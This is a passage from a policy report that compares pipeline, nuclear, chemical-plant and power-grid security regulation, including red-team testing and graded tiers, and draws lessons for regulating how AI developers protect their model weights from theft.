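TSA does not require operators to rotate them, so on a strict reading a company could practise the first and third every year and never rehearse the separation that mattered most at Colonial.

The annual reports address part of the objection, because operators must state how they judged whether their measures are effective and what they found. Their methods can include penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, and "red team" exercises, in which testers imitate a real attacker over a longer period. Such tests check whether a control works, which an inspector cannot do by reading a policy.

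TSA has not set a pass mark for the tests. If testers reach a control room workstation within an hour, the operator must address the weakness, but the text does not make the failed test itself a violation. The operator also proposes which tests to run, so it has some room to avoid those it expects to fail. TSA must approve the proposal, but estimates that an inspector spends four hours reviewing each one.

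Dempsey was therefore right about the label, even after the 2023 changes. But those changes make the directive a stronger management-based rule than the one he criticised, because a company can no longer simply write a plan and assume it works.

### Renewals and the proposed permanent rule

TSA renewed the directive again in July 2024, as 02E. The board of senior officials that reviews such orders ratified it on 23 August (DHS, 2025). Most of the changes were clarifications. For example, an operator that hires a security company to run its defences remains solely responsible for complying with the directive.

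TSA also changed a definition that affects which systems are covered. A system is critical if its failure would disrupt "business critical functions", which the 2024 text defines as whatever the operator determines it needs to meet its operational needs and the expectations of its supply chain. TSA stated that it did not intend to change which systems count, but the scope now depends on the company's own judgement, subject to TSA's power to add systems.

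The next version, 02F, took effect on 3 May 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), almost three months before 02E was due to expire. TSA's January 2026 statement lists 02F as the latest version. The directives have generally run for about a year, so TSA would have needed to renew 02F around May 2026, but it is unclear whether a new version has replaced it. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described pipeline operators as subject to TSA's directives.

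TSA has thus relied for five years on a power meant for orders that cannot wait for public comment. It said in July 2022 that it intended to start the normal rulemaking process, and it published an early notice that year. The proposed rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, followed on 7 November 2024. GAO, the auditor that had earlier criticised TSA's risk assessments, reported that TSA said the rule would build on the performance-based requirements in its directives.

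The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) counts about 293 companies and agencies that the proposed rule would cover, 115 of them in pipelines. The others are 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 long-distance bus operators, which would mainly have to report incidents. TSA put the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years.

Most of the proposal would be familiar to pipeline operators, who would still write a plan for TSA to approve and an assessment plan with yearly reports. They would also have to evaluate the whole company's cybersecurity every year and compare it with a target based on NIST's general framework. This partly addresses Dempsey's complaint that TSA had not tied the plans to a risk assessment. Any third-party assessors would have to be independent.

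The public comment period closed on 5 February 2025. In late June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that TSA had not finalized the rule. It pointed to a Trump administration order telling agencies to cut regulation, which could delay or narrow the rule. In its March 2026 cybersecurity strategy, the administration also promised "common-sense regulation" and less burden on industry.

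### What it costs and whether it works

TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), a notice published on 2 January, estimates that the existing requirements take 100 operators 80,231 hours a year. All but 231 of those hours come from the directive, and the rest from a separate voluntary review. That makes 800 hours per operator:

| Task | Hours per operator per year |
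|---|---|
| Updating the implementation plan | 400 |
| Updating the incident response plan | 80 |
| Writing the assessment plan and report | 160 |
| Keeping records for inspectors | 160 |

This is about two-fifths of one full-time job, or roughly $75,000 at TSA's wage rates. The estimate covers only paperwork, not firewalls, new controllers or testers. TSA checked it with only three companies, and after their feedback it raised the estimate for the assessment plan from 40 hours to 160 and doubled the one for records. Even so, the paperwork is a small amount of work for companies that mostly employ hundreds or thousands of people.

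TSA's own workload is smaller still, at 84 staff hours per operator to review the two plans and carry out the inspection. The agency spends about $1.2 million a year on the whole programme, including travel. Rules for AI developers would cover far fewer than 100 companies, so a regulator could spend many times as long on each.

TSA invited comments on its burden estimate in August 2025 and received none. Operators had sent hundreds of requests about the old directive, but they apparently had few objections to the new one, or at least to its paperwork requirements. This suggests that the rewrite solved the practical problem, but companies may also be content with a rule because it requires too little of them.

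TSA says that the measures reduce the impact of incidents, but its statement contains no evidence that pipelines have become harder to attack, such as a count of break-ins, test results or a comparison with the years before 2022. The Congressional Research Service's account of the proposed rule gives only the benefits that TSA expects.

Dempsey suggested that a federal bureau of cyber statistics match reports of attacks with the defences each victim had in place. For pipelines, the government already holds much of this information. Operators have had to report incidents to CISA since 2021, and TSA has their plans and yearly test results. These records cover the 100 operators that carry 85 percent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. There may be too few serious attacks on them to show which defences work, but the test results could at least show whether the same controls fail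 less often than they did in 2023. TSA may use the reports to analyse trends, but it has told the budget office that it will not publish information from them.

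## What an inspector can measure under each kind of rule

A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can specify a result, measure it and enforce it, as Dempsey argued in criticizing TSA's 2022 pipeline directive. Other kinds of rule are easier to check, but inspectors learn less from a clean inspection about whether the company is safe.

| Kind of rule | What an inspector can check | What a pass leaves open |
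|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Whether the control is in place | Whether an attacker can get round it |
| Management-based | Whether the plan is sound and the company follows it | Whether the plan covers what an attacker will try |
| Performance-based | Whether the company reached the measured result | Whether the test resembles the real danger |
| Principles-based | Whether the company did well enough, in the inspector's judgement | Whether another inspector would agree |

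Inspectors need to check even whether a control is in place. From 2016, the US Department of Defense let contractors certify for themselves that they met the NIST security standard for their systems, or had a plan to meet it. The department's inspector general examined ten of them in 2019. *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* (Dempsey, 2023) reports that seven did not enforce multi-factor authentication and six did not fix flaws in a timely manner. The authentication finding is hard to dispute because an inspector can see whether a login page asks for a second proof of identity. A contractor could dispute the finding about fixing flaws, because "timely" sets no specific deadline.

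Plans take more skill to judge. Under a 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Twitter had to improve its data security and have an outside assessor review it every two years. The assessor's report for 2019 to 2021 found that Twitter's controls met or exceeded the FTC's requirements, although an attacker had broken in during 2020 by tricking an employee. According to Peiter Zatko, a former head of security turned whistleblower, over half of the company's 8,000 employees still had privileged access in 2021, the flaw the FTC had originally complained about. An assessor could have tested this allegation by counting the accounts.

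### Why a quiet year proves little

Dempsey compares security goals with performance-based fire codes, under which an official has to predict how a building will behave in a fire and gets good data only after one happens. Similarly, a company that promises to keep out automated attacks on its passwords seems to be succeeding until one gets through.

A long run without incidents gives an inspector only weak evidence that an AI developer's security is good. Suppose one developer has a 10 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen and another has a 2 percent chance. The riskier developer still has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a theft, compared with 90 percent for the safer one.

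That example assumes that a developer notices every theft, but it may not notice when its weights are stolen. A developer whose weights have been stolen twice may have the same clean record as one that has never had a theft. Dempsey notes that a company that knows less about its own security has less to report. A regulator that rewarded clean records could therefore favour the companies with the worst monitoring.

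Attackers also adapt to the defences a rule produces, so a defence that worked last year may fail this year. Healey contrasts cybersecurity with his allspice example, in which the insects don't change tactics when a regulator publishes a limit.

Regulators could wait for a breach and then punish the company, but Dempsey sees problems with that too. An investigation after a breach tends to focus on the one mistake the attackers used and overlook the rest of the company's security. He also cites two British commentators who warned in 2007 that regulators who judge by outcomes may enforce too harshly after an incident, especially a politically charged one. Punishing the company also doesn't recover stolen model weights.

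### Volkswagen's engines and New Zealand's leaking houses

Performance rules have also gone wrong where regulators could measure something. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argued that the case for such rules remains largely theoretical, and that they work badly when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He did not conclude that governments should avoid them. His own summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), warned that some companies cheat, others meet the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them, and regulators focus on one goal and neglect others. Flexible rules can still lead to lawsuits, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found with its emissions limits.

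Volkswagen evaded the EPA's nitrogen oxide limits for seven years. Its cars' computers apparently detected a connection to laboratory test equipment, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone assumed. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, according to another Coglianese essay, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review.

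The EPA had seen something similar in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but the agency alleged that on the road the onboard computers changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive. The manufacturers disputed this but agreed to pay $83 million after the EPA sued them in 1998, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog.

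Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew what a test looked like. A company facing a security test could legally exploit the same kind of knowledge, for example by putting its best staff on duty the week the testers come.

Regulators can also measure the wrong thing in good faith. When US regulators first required child-resistant packaging, they did not test whether adults could open it. Many adults struggled with the caps and left the bottles open, which increased the risk to children, and regulators took years to add the adult test. If a regulator of AI developers measured only outside break-ins, a company could pass and still have an employee steal the weights.

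New Zealand's building rules failed more slowly. In 1991 the country replaced prescriptive building codes with a performance-based law, partly so that builders could innovate. Builders took up a Mediterranean style with seamless cladding, no drainage gap behind it and untreated timber frames. They adopted these features at different times and for different reasons, and each removed a defence against damp. Water got through the cladding and rotted the frames.

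*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates of between 22,000 and 89,000 affected homes and a liability of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Many of the builders' and architects' companies no longer existed when the damage was discovered, so the local authorities that had approved the houses bore most of the cost. Central government then subsidised repairs for owners who gave up their legal claims.

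Zuccollo and Hensen blame the law itself, but also poor evidence about the new methods and a slow response to early warnings. They cite a rough calculation by the economist Brent Layton, who put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. The new rules would have offset that cost if they had raised builders' productivity by 1.8 percent a year, but whether they did is unknown. The government revised the law in 2004, and according to Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), the new regime was more cautious but still performance-based.

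No official could measure on the day a house was approved whether it would stay dry for 20 years, and an inspector has the same difficulty measuring whether model weights will stay secure. A developer could also weaken its defences gradually, by giving a new supplier access one month and dropping an inconvenient login check the next, with a sensible reason each time.

### What happened to the two-hour goal

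Recovery time avoids most of these problems. Under the two-hour goal of 2003, an inspector could compare every clearing firm's recovery time with the same number. By 2020, each firm's board set its own tolerance, a change Healey treats as a move from a performance-based approach to a principles-based one.

An inspector can still time a recovery under the later approach, but first has to judge whether the board picked a sensible limit. A firm that allows itself twelve hours and recovers in eleven has met its own standard, although it would have missed the old two-hour goal.

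Companies can produce this evidence without waiting for a disaster. *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (Healey, 2026) describes how Netflix deliberately takes parts of its own systems offline, from single servers to whole regions, so that its engineers build systems that survive outages. A company that does this could show a regulator that it had already recovered from ten outages that day. The closest equivalent for theft is to have someone try to steal the model weights.

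### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on power plants since 1991. Each plant must be able to defeat a **design basis threat**, an attacker that the regulator describes in advance. The threat for power reactors is sabotage that would release radiation, while for fuel facilities that hold the most sensitive nuclear material it is theft, which is closer to the problem of protecting model weights.

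A nuclear plant's design basis threat describes the attackers the plant has to stop, which settles how much security is enough. TSA, by contrast, told pipeline operators to "prevent unauthorized access" without saying by whom. A nuclear plant isn't responsible for defeating an army, but it may be open to any attack the description leaves out. According to Edwin Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after the September 11 attacks but never required plants to defend against aircraft or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has criticised the NRC's security rules for years.

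Congress wrote the mock attacks into law in 2005. At least once every three years, the NRC must evaluate each plant's security with "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to get past the plant's guards. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must deal with any conflict of interest that could affect the result. Lyman compares them to a sophisticated version of laser tag. The guards try to stop the attackers from simulating the destruction of enough safety equipment to disrupt cooling of the reactor core.

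The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) explains how the agency has scored the exercises. The inspection team's leader rates the plant's performance "effective" or "ineffective", or "indeterminate" if the result is unclear. The NRC treats an ineffective exercise as a failure of the plant's protective strategy, and the plant must correct the problem. But it classes the failure as having "very low safety significance", so the formal consequences have been mild. The agency reports to Congress every year on its security inspections, including the outcomes of the exercises.

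Plants have failed these tests, which is some evidence that the tests are real. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman writes that the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and that the agency did so that summer but reversed its decision after staff leaked their objections to the press. He puts the recent failure rate at about five to ten percent of plants each year.

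The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the NRC changed both the assumed attackers and the programme in between. But Lyman has no obvious reason to exaggerate the improvement, so the plants probably got better. Pipeline regulators have no similar figure.

The staff paper also describes the limits of these exercises. A single one may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one route into the plant. Simulations and time-outs can distort the result, and inspectors struggle to simulate some tactics fairly, such as crawling through a narrow opening in the security boundary. The staff therefore wanted two exercises on each visit.

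### The NRC's retreat from pass and fail

Until recently, the NRC led the exercises itself. In January 2026 it began a new cycle in which it ran one exercise and the plant ran another while inspectors watched. President Trump had ordered a wider reform of the agency in May 2025, and the staff's February paper proposed further changes to the exercises. Under the proposal, the NRC would run a single visit with two exercises. Plants could write the scenarios, and the NRC would choose the targets and attack routes and approve the finished scenarios.

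On 3 April the commissioners went further than their staff had asked and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that plants would then lead the exercises and the NRC would observe one, rather than the two its staff wanted.

The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". A plant that loses will no longer receive a formal finding, although inspectors can still follow up on weaknesses, and the yearly report to Congress will no longer give outcomes. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the labels made people care about who had won instead of what they could learn. The staff paper similarly described disputes over scenario planning. Both points are believable because a plant that risks a bad mark has a reason to argue for an easier test. But without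 the labels, there will be no simple measure of whether the guards can do their job.

Groom also said that plants know their buildings better than the NRC does, which would make the scenarios more realistic. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) states that the agency keeps the power to review and approve scenarios. Lyman replies that self-run exercises give plants too many chances to favour their own guards, and he calls the decision "legally dubious". The law's text gives him some support, since it orders the Commission itself to conduct the evaluations. According to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report, the NRC answered that conflicts of interest matter much less once nobody passes or fails, which may be true, but because the result itself matters less.

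The staff also planned to cap how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. The system would resemble one at the Department of Energy. The industry would draft a method for scoring a scenario's difficulty, and the NRC would review it. The aim is to keep scenarios hard but reasonable for a private guard force. The staff accepted that people might conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat.

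Staff time explains some of this. The NRC's force-on-force inspection takes 131 staff hours per plant each year, averaged over three years, and the NRC staff's version would have cut that to between 48 and 69. Nuclear News reported that force-on-force hours would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, but the staff's table shows that those numbers cover all security inspections.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would also rewrite the agency's security regulations. In its press release, the agency promised to replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a "performance-based framework". Lyman objects that under the new definitions, a deliberately caused meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would not count as sabotage if the projected radiation doses stayed within set limits. The NRC extended the comment period in July. If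 it adopts the proposal, it will call more of its rules performance-based while it stops recording whether plants pass their main performance test.

### How far a red team can copy this

A red team is the obvious counterpart, for a company's computers, of the NRC's mock attackers. But the NRC relies on ordinary inspections for the computers at nuclear plants. It has spent 70 hours per plant on cybersecurity every two years and is moving to 63 hours every three years. Its staff concede that the longer gap between inspections could delay the discovery of flaws that plants miss.

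Testing an AI developer's security is difficult partly because there are so many routes to the weights. A nuclear plant has a fence and a limited number of ways through it, but an AI developer has thousands of accounts, outside suppliers and staff with legitimate access to the weights. A team with a few weeks will try only some of these routes, and it can't try others at all because a company can't let testers bribe or threaten its engineers.

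Testers can get around some of these limits by assuming an unknown software flaw exists and starting with control of one employee's laptop, rather than spending the whole exercise looking for a flaw that a foreign intelligence service might already have. The company can also put a worthless file of the same size next to the real weights and protect it in the same way. Testers can then measure whether the file leaves the company's network and how long the security team takes to notice. Such a test is much closer to a performance standard than anything in the pipeline directive.

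Security tests are also hard to repeat. The child-resistant cap stays the same after the panel of children has tested it, but companies change their software constantly, so a result from March may no longer hold in April. Two testing teams may differ greatly in skill too. Healey (2026) thinks automation and AI can help, because companies can now test their defences continuously instead of once or twice a year. He sits on the advisory board of one of the firms he names as selling this service, but his point seems right, since continuous testing catches new mistakes sooner. A tool that runs the same methods every night may still keep missing the same weakness.

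The hardest result to interpret is a failed attack. If a team fails *n* times in a row, and each attempt is an independent try at the same defences, the highest success rate *p* consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The NRC's staff wanted two exercises per visit. If an attack team fails both, its true success rate could still be as high as 78 percent. After ten failures, it could be as high as 26 percent. A regulator would need 59 failures in a row to show that fewer than one attempt in 20 would succeed.

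Even those numbers apply only to attackers no more capable than the testers. If a red team gives up after a month, that is weak evidence that a state able to spend two years on the same target would also fail. Regulators can reduce this problem by using better testers, though it is not obvious who could simulate a top state attacker against an AI developer.

A successful attack proves much more than a failed one, because it shows that at least one route was open to a team of known skill in a known time. The company can't then dismiss that route as theoretical. Red-teaming therefore works better for finding companies that fall short of a standard than for certifying that a company meets it. An inspector could reasonably treat a stolen dummy file as evidence of a violation, but shouldn't conclude that a company is secure because its file wasn't stolen.

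### The case for specific rules

An inspector can cheaply check whether a company requires multi-factor authentication and usually get a clear answer, whereas a mock attack is expensive and its result can be ambiguous. This is the main practical argument for prescriptive rules, and it applies even when nobody knows exactly how much each control reduces the risk.

Specific rules also give companies legal certainty. Healey argues that a clear rule gives a company a better defence against private lawsuits than a vague principle does, and helps protect its security officer from prosecution. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the UK government, writes that precise rules limit a regulator's discretion. Regulators have used precise rules where the danger is serious or where they want bad practice to change quickly. Both conditions arguably hold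 for model weights.

Decker also found that some companies mistook a move to general goals for a sign that the regulator would be more lenient. Detailed rules have failed too. The US inquiry into Three Mile Island complained that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons" with too little training in the principles of reactor safety.

Some evidence suggests that a mixture of the two kinds of rule works best. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compared breaches of personal information between 2000 and 2010 at companies under different kinds of law. US federal health and finance laws made companies write their own security plans. State laws required companies to disclose breaches but favoured those that used specified protections, which in practice pushed companies to adopt them. The combination prevented substantially more breaches than either kind of law alone.

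Thaw's data cover thefts of consumer records that were discovered, so they aren't direct evidence about spies who steal a single file and are never noticed. But his result makes sense for weights too, since a company can forget a basic control in an otherwise good plan, and a list of controls can miss a weakness specific to one company.

In 2023, finance-sector representatives told the White House that chief information security officers and other senior cyber staff spent "30 percent to upwards of 50 percent" of their time on regulatory compliance. The industry reported these figures itself and wanted fewer rules, but even 30 percent would be a large share of the working week for people responsible for stopping attacks.

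It is less clear that specific rules are to blame. Financial firms, for which Healey recommends principles, already answer to many regulators, so they may spend much of the time proving the same thing repeatedly in different formats. Healey (2026) suggests letting computer systems report their own settings in a standard machine-readable form, which would suit prescriptive rules particularly well. A server can automatically report whether it requires a second login check, but a person still has to explain in writing why a plan is adequate.

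## How chemical-plant and power-grid rules set graded levels

Regulators rarely want the same security from every company, because an attack would do far more harm at some sites than at others. The US government's rules for chemical plants described how well a site at each level should perform and let the owner choose the measures. The organisation that writes security standards for the US power grid instead listed specific controls for each level. A regulator that wanted to set graded levels for model weights could start from either design.

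### Sorting chemical plants into four tiers

In the Homeland Security Appropriations Act of 2007, Congress told DHS to regulate security at high-risk chemical sites. DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007. The main worries were that terrorists might release a toxic chemical near a town or steal the ingredients of a bomb.

Owners first compared their stock with a list of dangerous chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) sets the threshold for certain chemical weapons at 100 grams in total and lets owners ignore propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. Owners who reached a threshold had 60 days to answer a screening questionnaire.

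DHS used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, from tier 1 for the highest risk to tier 4 for the lowest. The owner then had 90 days to assess the site's vulnerabilities. After DHS confirmed or changed the tier, the owner had 120 days to write a site security plan. If the plan looked adequate, DHS sent inspectors to the site. DHS approved the plan only after that visit, and the owner then had to carry it out. Owners in tiers 1 and 2 had to answer the questionnaire again about two years after approval, and those in tiers 3 and 4 after about three.

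DHS defined a high-risk site by the harm a successful attack could do to people, national security or the economy. In practice it looked at harm to people, and by 2009 it had not listed any site for its importance to national security or the economy.

A site took the tier of its most dangerous asset, but the owner did not have to protect everything on it equally. DHS's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) gives the example of a site with a tier 2 theft risk in one building and tier 4 release risks in 20 storage tanks. The whole site counts as tier 2, but the tanks need only tier 4 measures.

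An AI developer could similarly put strict controls on the servers that hold its most capable model and lighter ones on the rest of the company. This works less well for computers than for chemical tanks because, as the guidance warned, a seemingly unimportant computer system may be a route into a critical one. The developer would have to cut those routes before relaxing controls elsewhere.

### One sentence, four strengths

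Every high-risk site had to meet 18 "risk-based performance standards", which ranged from controlling access to keeping records. The first was one line long: "Secure and monitor the perimeter of the facility." The line was the same for all tiers. DHS used its guidance to describe how well a site in each tier should do it:

| Tier | Intruders | Chance of getting in unnoticed | When the monitoring should work |
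|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thwart most | Extremely low | In complete darkness, bad weather and power cuts |
| 2 | Thwart or delay most | Very low | In ambient light, bad weather and unsteady power |
| 3 | Delay a significant portion | Low | In ambient light |
| 4 | Delay a portion | Not stated | Patrols, or a system that works in any light |

DHS did not define the tiers numerically, so an inspector had to judge whether an intruder's chance of crossing a fence unseen was "very low" or "low". DHS suggested the same fence for all four tiers, but in the top two it added a clear strip on either side so that guards could see people coming. The tiers were also not consistently ordered by strictness. Read literally, the tier 4 description required an owner who chose cameras over patrols to have cameras that worked in any light, which is more than the tier 3 description required.

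DHS called the 18 CFATS standards performance standards and quoted the White House budget office's definition, which includes criteria for verifying compliance. The CFATS standards set goals but mostly lacked those criteria. Under the definitions used so far, they were principles-based, and the duty to write and follow a plan was management-based.

One standard came closer to being measurable by requiring owners to detect an attack early and delay it long enough for help to arrive. The guidance illustrates this with a timeline from Sandia National Laboratory. At a site without barriers or monitoring, no one notices the attackers until six minutes into the attack, and responders arrive too late. At a better-protected site, the alarm goes off at the fence and responders arrive in time. An inspector could time a drill and compare the delay after detection with the response time, but the standard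 required only "sufficient" time.

### The cyber standard

The eighth standard told owners to deter cyber sabotage, including by preventing unauthorised access to the systems that control chemical processes. Here the tiers differed much less. DHS gave a single summary for all four, a low risk of a successful attack on the site's critical systems, and varied only some of its examples:

| Subject | Tier 1 | Tier 4 |
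|---|---|---|
| Security logs | Review daily | Review weekly |
| Network monitoring | Near real time, with immediate alerts | No speed stated |
| Incident response | Available around the clock | Available, no hours stated |
| IT management, system administration and IT security | Three different people | Not all the same person |
| Staff training | Before access to critical systems | Within a reasonable time of getting access |
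| Records of critical systems | Inventory and network diagrams | Inventory only |

An inspector can check exactly whether logs are reviewed daily or weekly, but a thief who needs three hours to copy a file will probably have finished before either review. The immediate alerts matter more, if someone is there to act on them.

Owners did not strictly have to do any of this. DHS wrote that its examples were for "exemplary purposes only", though Healey describes a round-the-clock response capability as a chemical-sector requirement. An owner could fall short of an example and still comply, because DHS judged each site as a whole, case by case.

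### Why inspectors could not insist on a control

DHS had little choice about this flexibility because Congress had barred it from rejecting a security plan over the presence or absence of a particular measure. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the measures in a plan had to address the site's vulnerabilities and the standards "in combination". An inspector who found that a plant did not use multi-factor authentication could not reject its plan on that ground alone. The inspector had to show that the owner's cybersecurity measures, taken together, failed to meet the standard.

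The bar made some sense for chemicals. The rules covered university laboratories as well as large manufacturing plants, and DHS did not expect the same measures from both. Sites also faced different dangers. An owner worried about an explosion needs barriers to keep vehicles away from the tanks, while the guidance on theft suggested tracking the stock, never leaving one person alone with it, and checking people and vehicles on the way out.

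The anti-theft measures are the closest match for model weights, although a stock count would reveal a stolen drum but not a copied file. The ban on requiring particular security measures would be harder to justify for AI developers, because only a few companies are at the frontier and they resemble one another far more than a university laboratory resembles a chemical plant. Under such a ban, a regulator would have to argue for multi-factor authentication at every company.

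Congress itself softened this approach in 2014 by telling DHS to write "prescriptive guidance" for tier 3 and tier 4 sites that wanted faster approval of their plans. The guidance had to name specific measures that would be sufficient, but owners could still submit their own designs. This made sense for small sites, where the person responsible for security may have several other jobs and would rather have a list.

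### Slow approvals and the 2023 lapse

DHS had to judge each plan separately, which took years. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2012) reported that no site had completed the process more than five years after DHS issued the rules. By December 2014 DHS had approved plans for 900 sites, or about 37 a month since the earlier report, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). Both reports listed the amount of detail owners submitted, DHS's management of the programme and the number of available inspectors as likely causes of delay.

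Some of the standards also reached the lower tiers late. The 2007 rules required owners to have measures for identifying staff with terrorist ties, but CISA did not bring tier 3 and tier 4 sites into its vetting programme until July 2019, according to CISA's page *Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, which describes the step as closing the final gap.

TSA approved its pipeline plans faster, but it had far fewer to read. A regulator of AI developers would probably also have few plans to read. The harder problem would be finding officials who could judge them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven cases including the chemical rules, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that such programmes work less well when elements such as institutional capacity are weak.

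Congress let the CFATS programme expire on 28 July 2023. According to a notice in CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 8 — Cyber*, the agency could no longer inspect sites, require owners to report their chemicals or make them carry out plans it had already approved, but it encouraged them to keep their measures in place. The 18 standards were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

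The lapse would have stopped inspections under any kind of rule, but it did particular damage to this one. Each approved plan was a commitment by one owner to one agency, and DHS let only people it had certified read it. Once the agency lost its authority, neighbours and insurers had no public list of controls against which to check a plant. TSA's pipeline directive has the same weakness, because it also depends on regular renewal and secret plans.

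### High, medium and low on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover the security of the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In 2013 FERC approved version 5, under which power companies rate their computer systems as having a low, medium or high impact on the reliable operation of the grid.

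In ReliabilityFirst's summary, *CIP low impact from the ground up*, systems at major control centres rate high. Those at larger control centres, large substations and large generators rate medium, and everything else the standards cover rates low.

NERC attached numbers to some of the criteria. According to Power Magazine, the relevant threshold for most centres that control power stations is 1,500 megawatts. A company that runs three 600-megawatt stations from one centre controls 1,800 megawatts, so the centre rates medium. If the company moved one station to a separate centre, the original centre would control 1,200 megawatts and might rate low, unless it met another criterion.

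An auditor can check a threshold like that in minutes, but companies can also adjust their operations to avoid it. If a government set security levels for model weights by a single number, such as the computing power used in training, it should expect some developers to stay just below a threshold.

The rating then determines which controls apply. Certrec, which sells compliance services, says that high-impact systems must meet the full set of standards from CIP-003 to CIP-011, including network isolation and internal monitoring. Medium-impact systems must meet most of the same standards, without certain provisions reserved for the high group. A higher rating on the grid therefore adds requirements, whereas a higher tier at the chemical plants meant a stronger adjective in the requirement.

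A company's duty to identify its systems depends on their impact rating. Under NERC's *CIP-002-8*, a version of the rating standard, a company must identify every high-impact and medium-impact system at each site. For low-impact systems, it has to identify only the sites that contain one and does not have to list the systems themselves.

Suppose a substation has 30 such systems. If they rate medium, an auditor can pick any of the 30 from the company's list and ask for proof that it has the required controls. If they rate low, the company may have only the substation's name on file, and the auditor cannot easily tell whether the company has overlooked a system. ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees compliance, points out that there are many low-impact sites, so the lightest duties apply to the largest group. NERC presumably reasons that losing one such site would do little harm,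 but that is less reassuring if an attacker can reach many of them at once.

### Harm if lost, and strength of the attacker

Both systems grade a site by the harm a successful attack would cause, and neither describes the attackers. DHS gave chemical owners seven attack scenarios to consider, such as a vehicle bomb, an assault team and theft, but no separate scenario for a cyberattack. It added that these were not design basis threats like those for nuclear plants, and that sites did not have to be able to defeat each one.

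This would be a serious gap in a rule for weights. Suppose a regulator put a model in the top tier because a thief could use it to help make a biological weapon. The developer would know it had to do more than developers in lower tiers, but not whether it had to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Stopping the intelligence service would cost far more and might change how the developer's researchers work every day.

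Harm is still a reasonable way to decide which models need the most protection, but it is harder to measure for models than for chemicals. An official can weigh a chemical and look up its toxicity, while people disagree about how much a stolen model would help someone do damage. A chemical owner can also reduce the harm by storing less, and under CFATS an owner who changed its operations could ask DHS to review its status. Keeping fewer copies of model weights does not reduce the harm from a theft, because a thief needs only one copy. A rule for weights would therefore need to use harm to choose the level and a description of the attacker to define what the level requires.

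### Who decides, and whether inspectors would agree

Before approving a chemical site's plan, DHS officials assigned the site's tier and then judged whether the plan was good enough. Power companies rate their own systems, and auditors check the records afterwards. A company has an obvious reason to rate its systems low, but the criteria limit this because an auditor can check the megawatt totals.

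DHS wrote the guidance partly to make its inspectors' judgments consistent, but it also said the required level of performance would be unique to each site. Two competent inspectors could reach different but defensible conclusions about whether the same plant's risk was "very low."

Grid auditors should disagree less, although numerical criteria did not remove every doubt. Alrich (2014), a blogger who follows the standards closely, complained that NERC had not made clear whether equipment he called "segregated cyber assets" rated low or fell outside the standards. He thought the wording slightly favoured low, but would accept either answer as long as NERC gave one, so that each company did not have to decide for itself. NERC later asked FERC to approve a formal interpretation of the rating standard (*Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Interpretation*).

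Such a ruling can settle the question for every power company at once. A chemical plant's owner could learn very little from a DHS inspector's decision that another plant's fence was good enough, especially since the security plans were confidential. This difference is probably the strongest argument for writing levels as lists.

There is little evidence on how well either the chemical-plant or the power-grid rules worked. The Congressional Research Service counted approved plans, which shows that DHS was slow to approve them but not whether the plants became harder to break into. Grid auditors can count missing controls, but that doesn't show how well the grid would withstand an attack either. Neither count is comparable to the result of a mock attack on a nuclear plant.

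The grid rules give the most important systems the longest list of requirements and low-impact sites the lightest duties. After 2014 the chemical rules instead offered a list to the two lowest tiers, while the two highest still had to justify their own plans.

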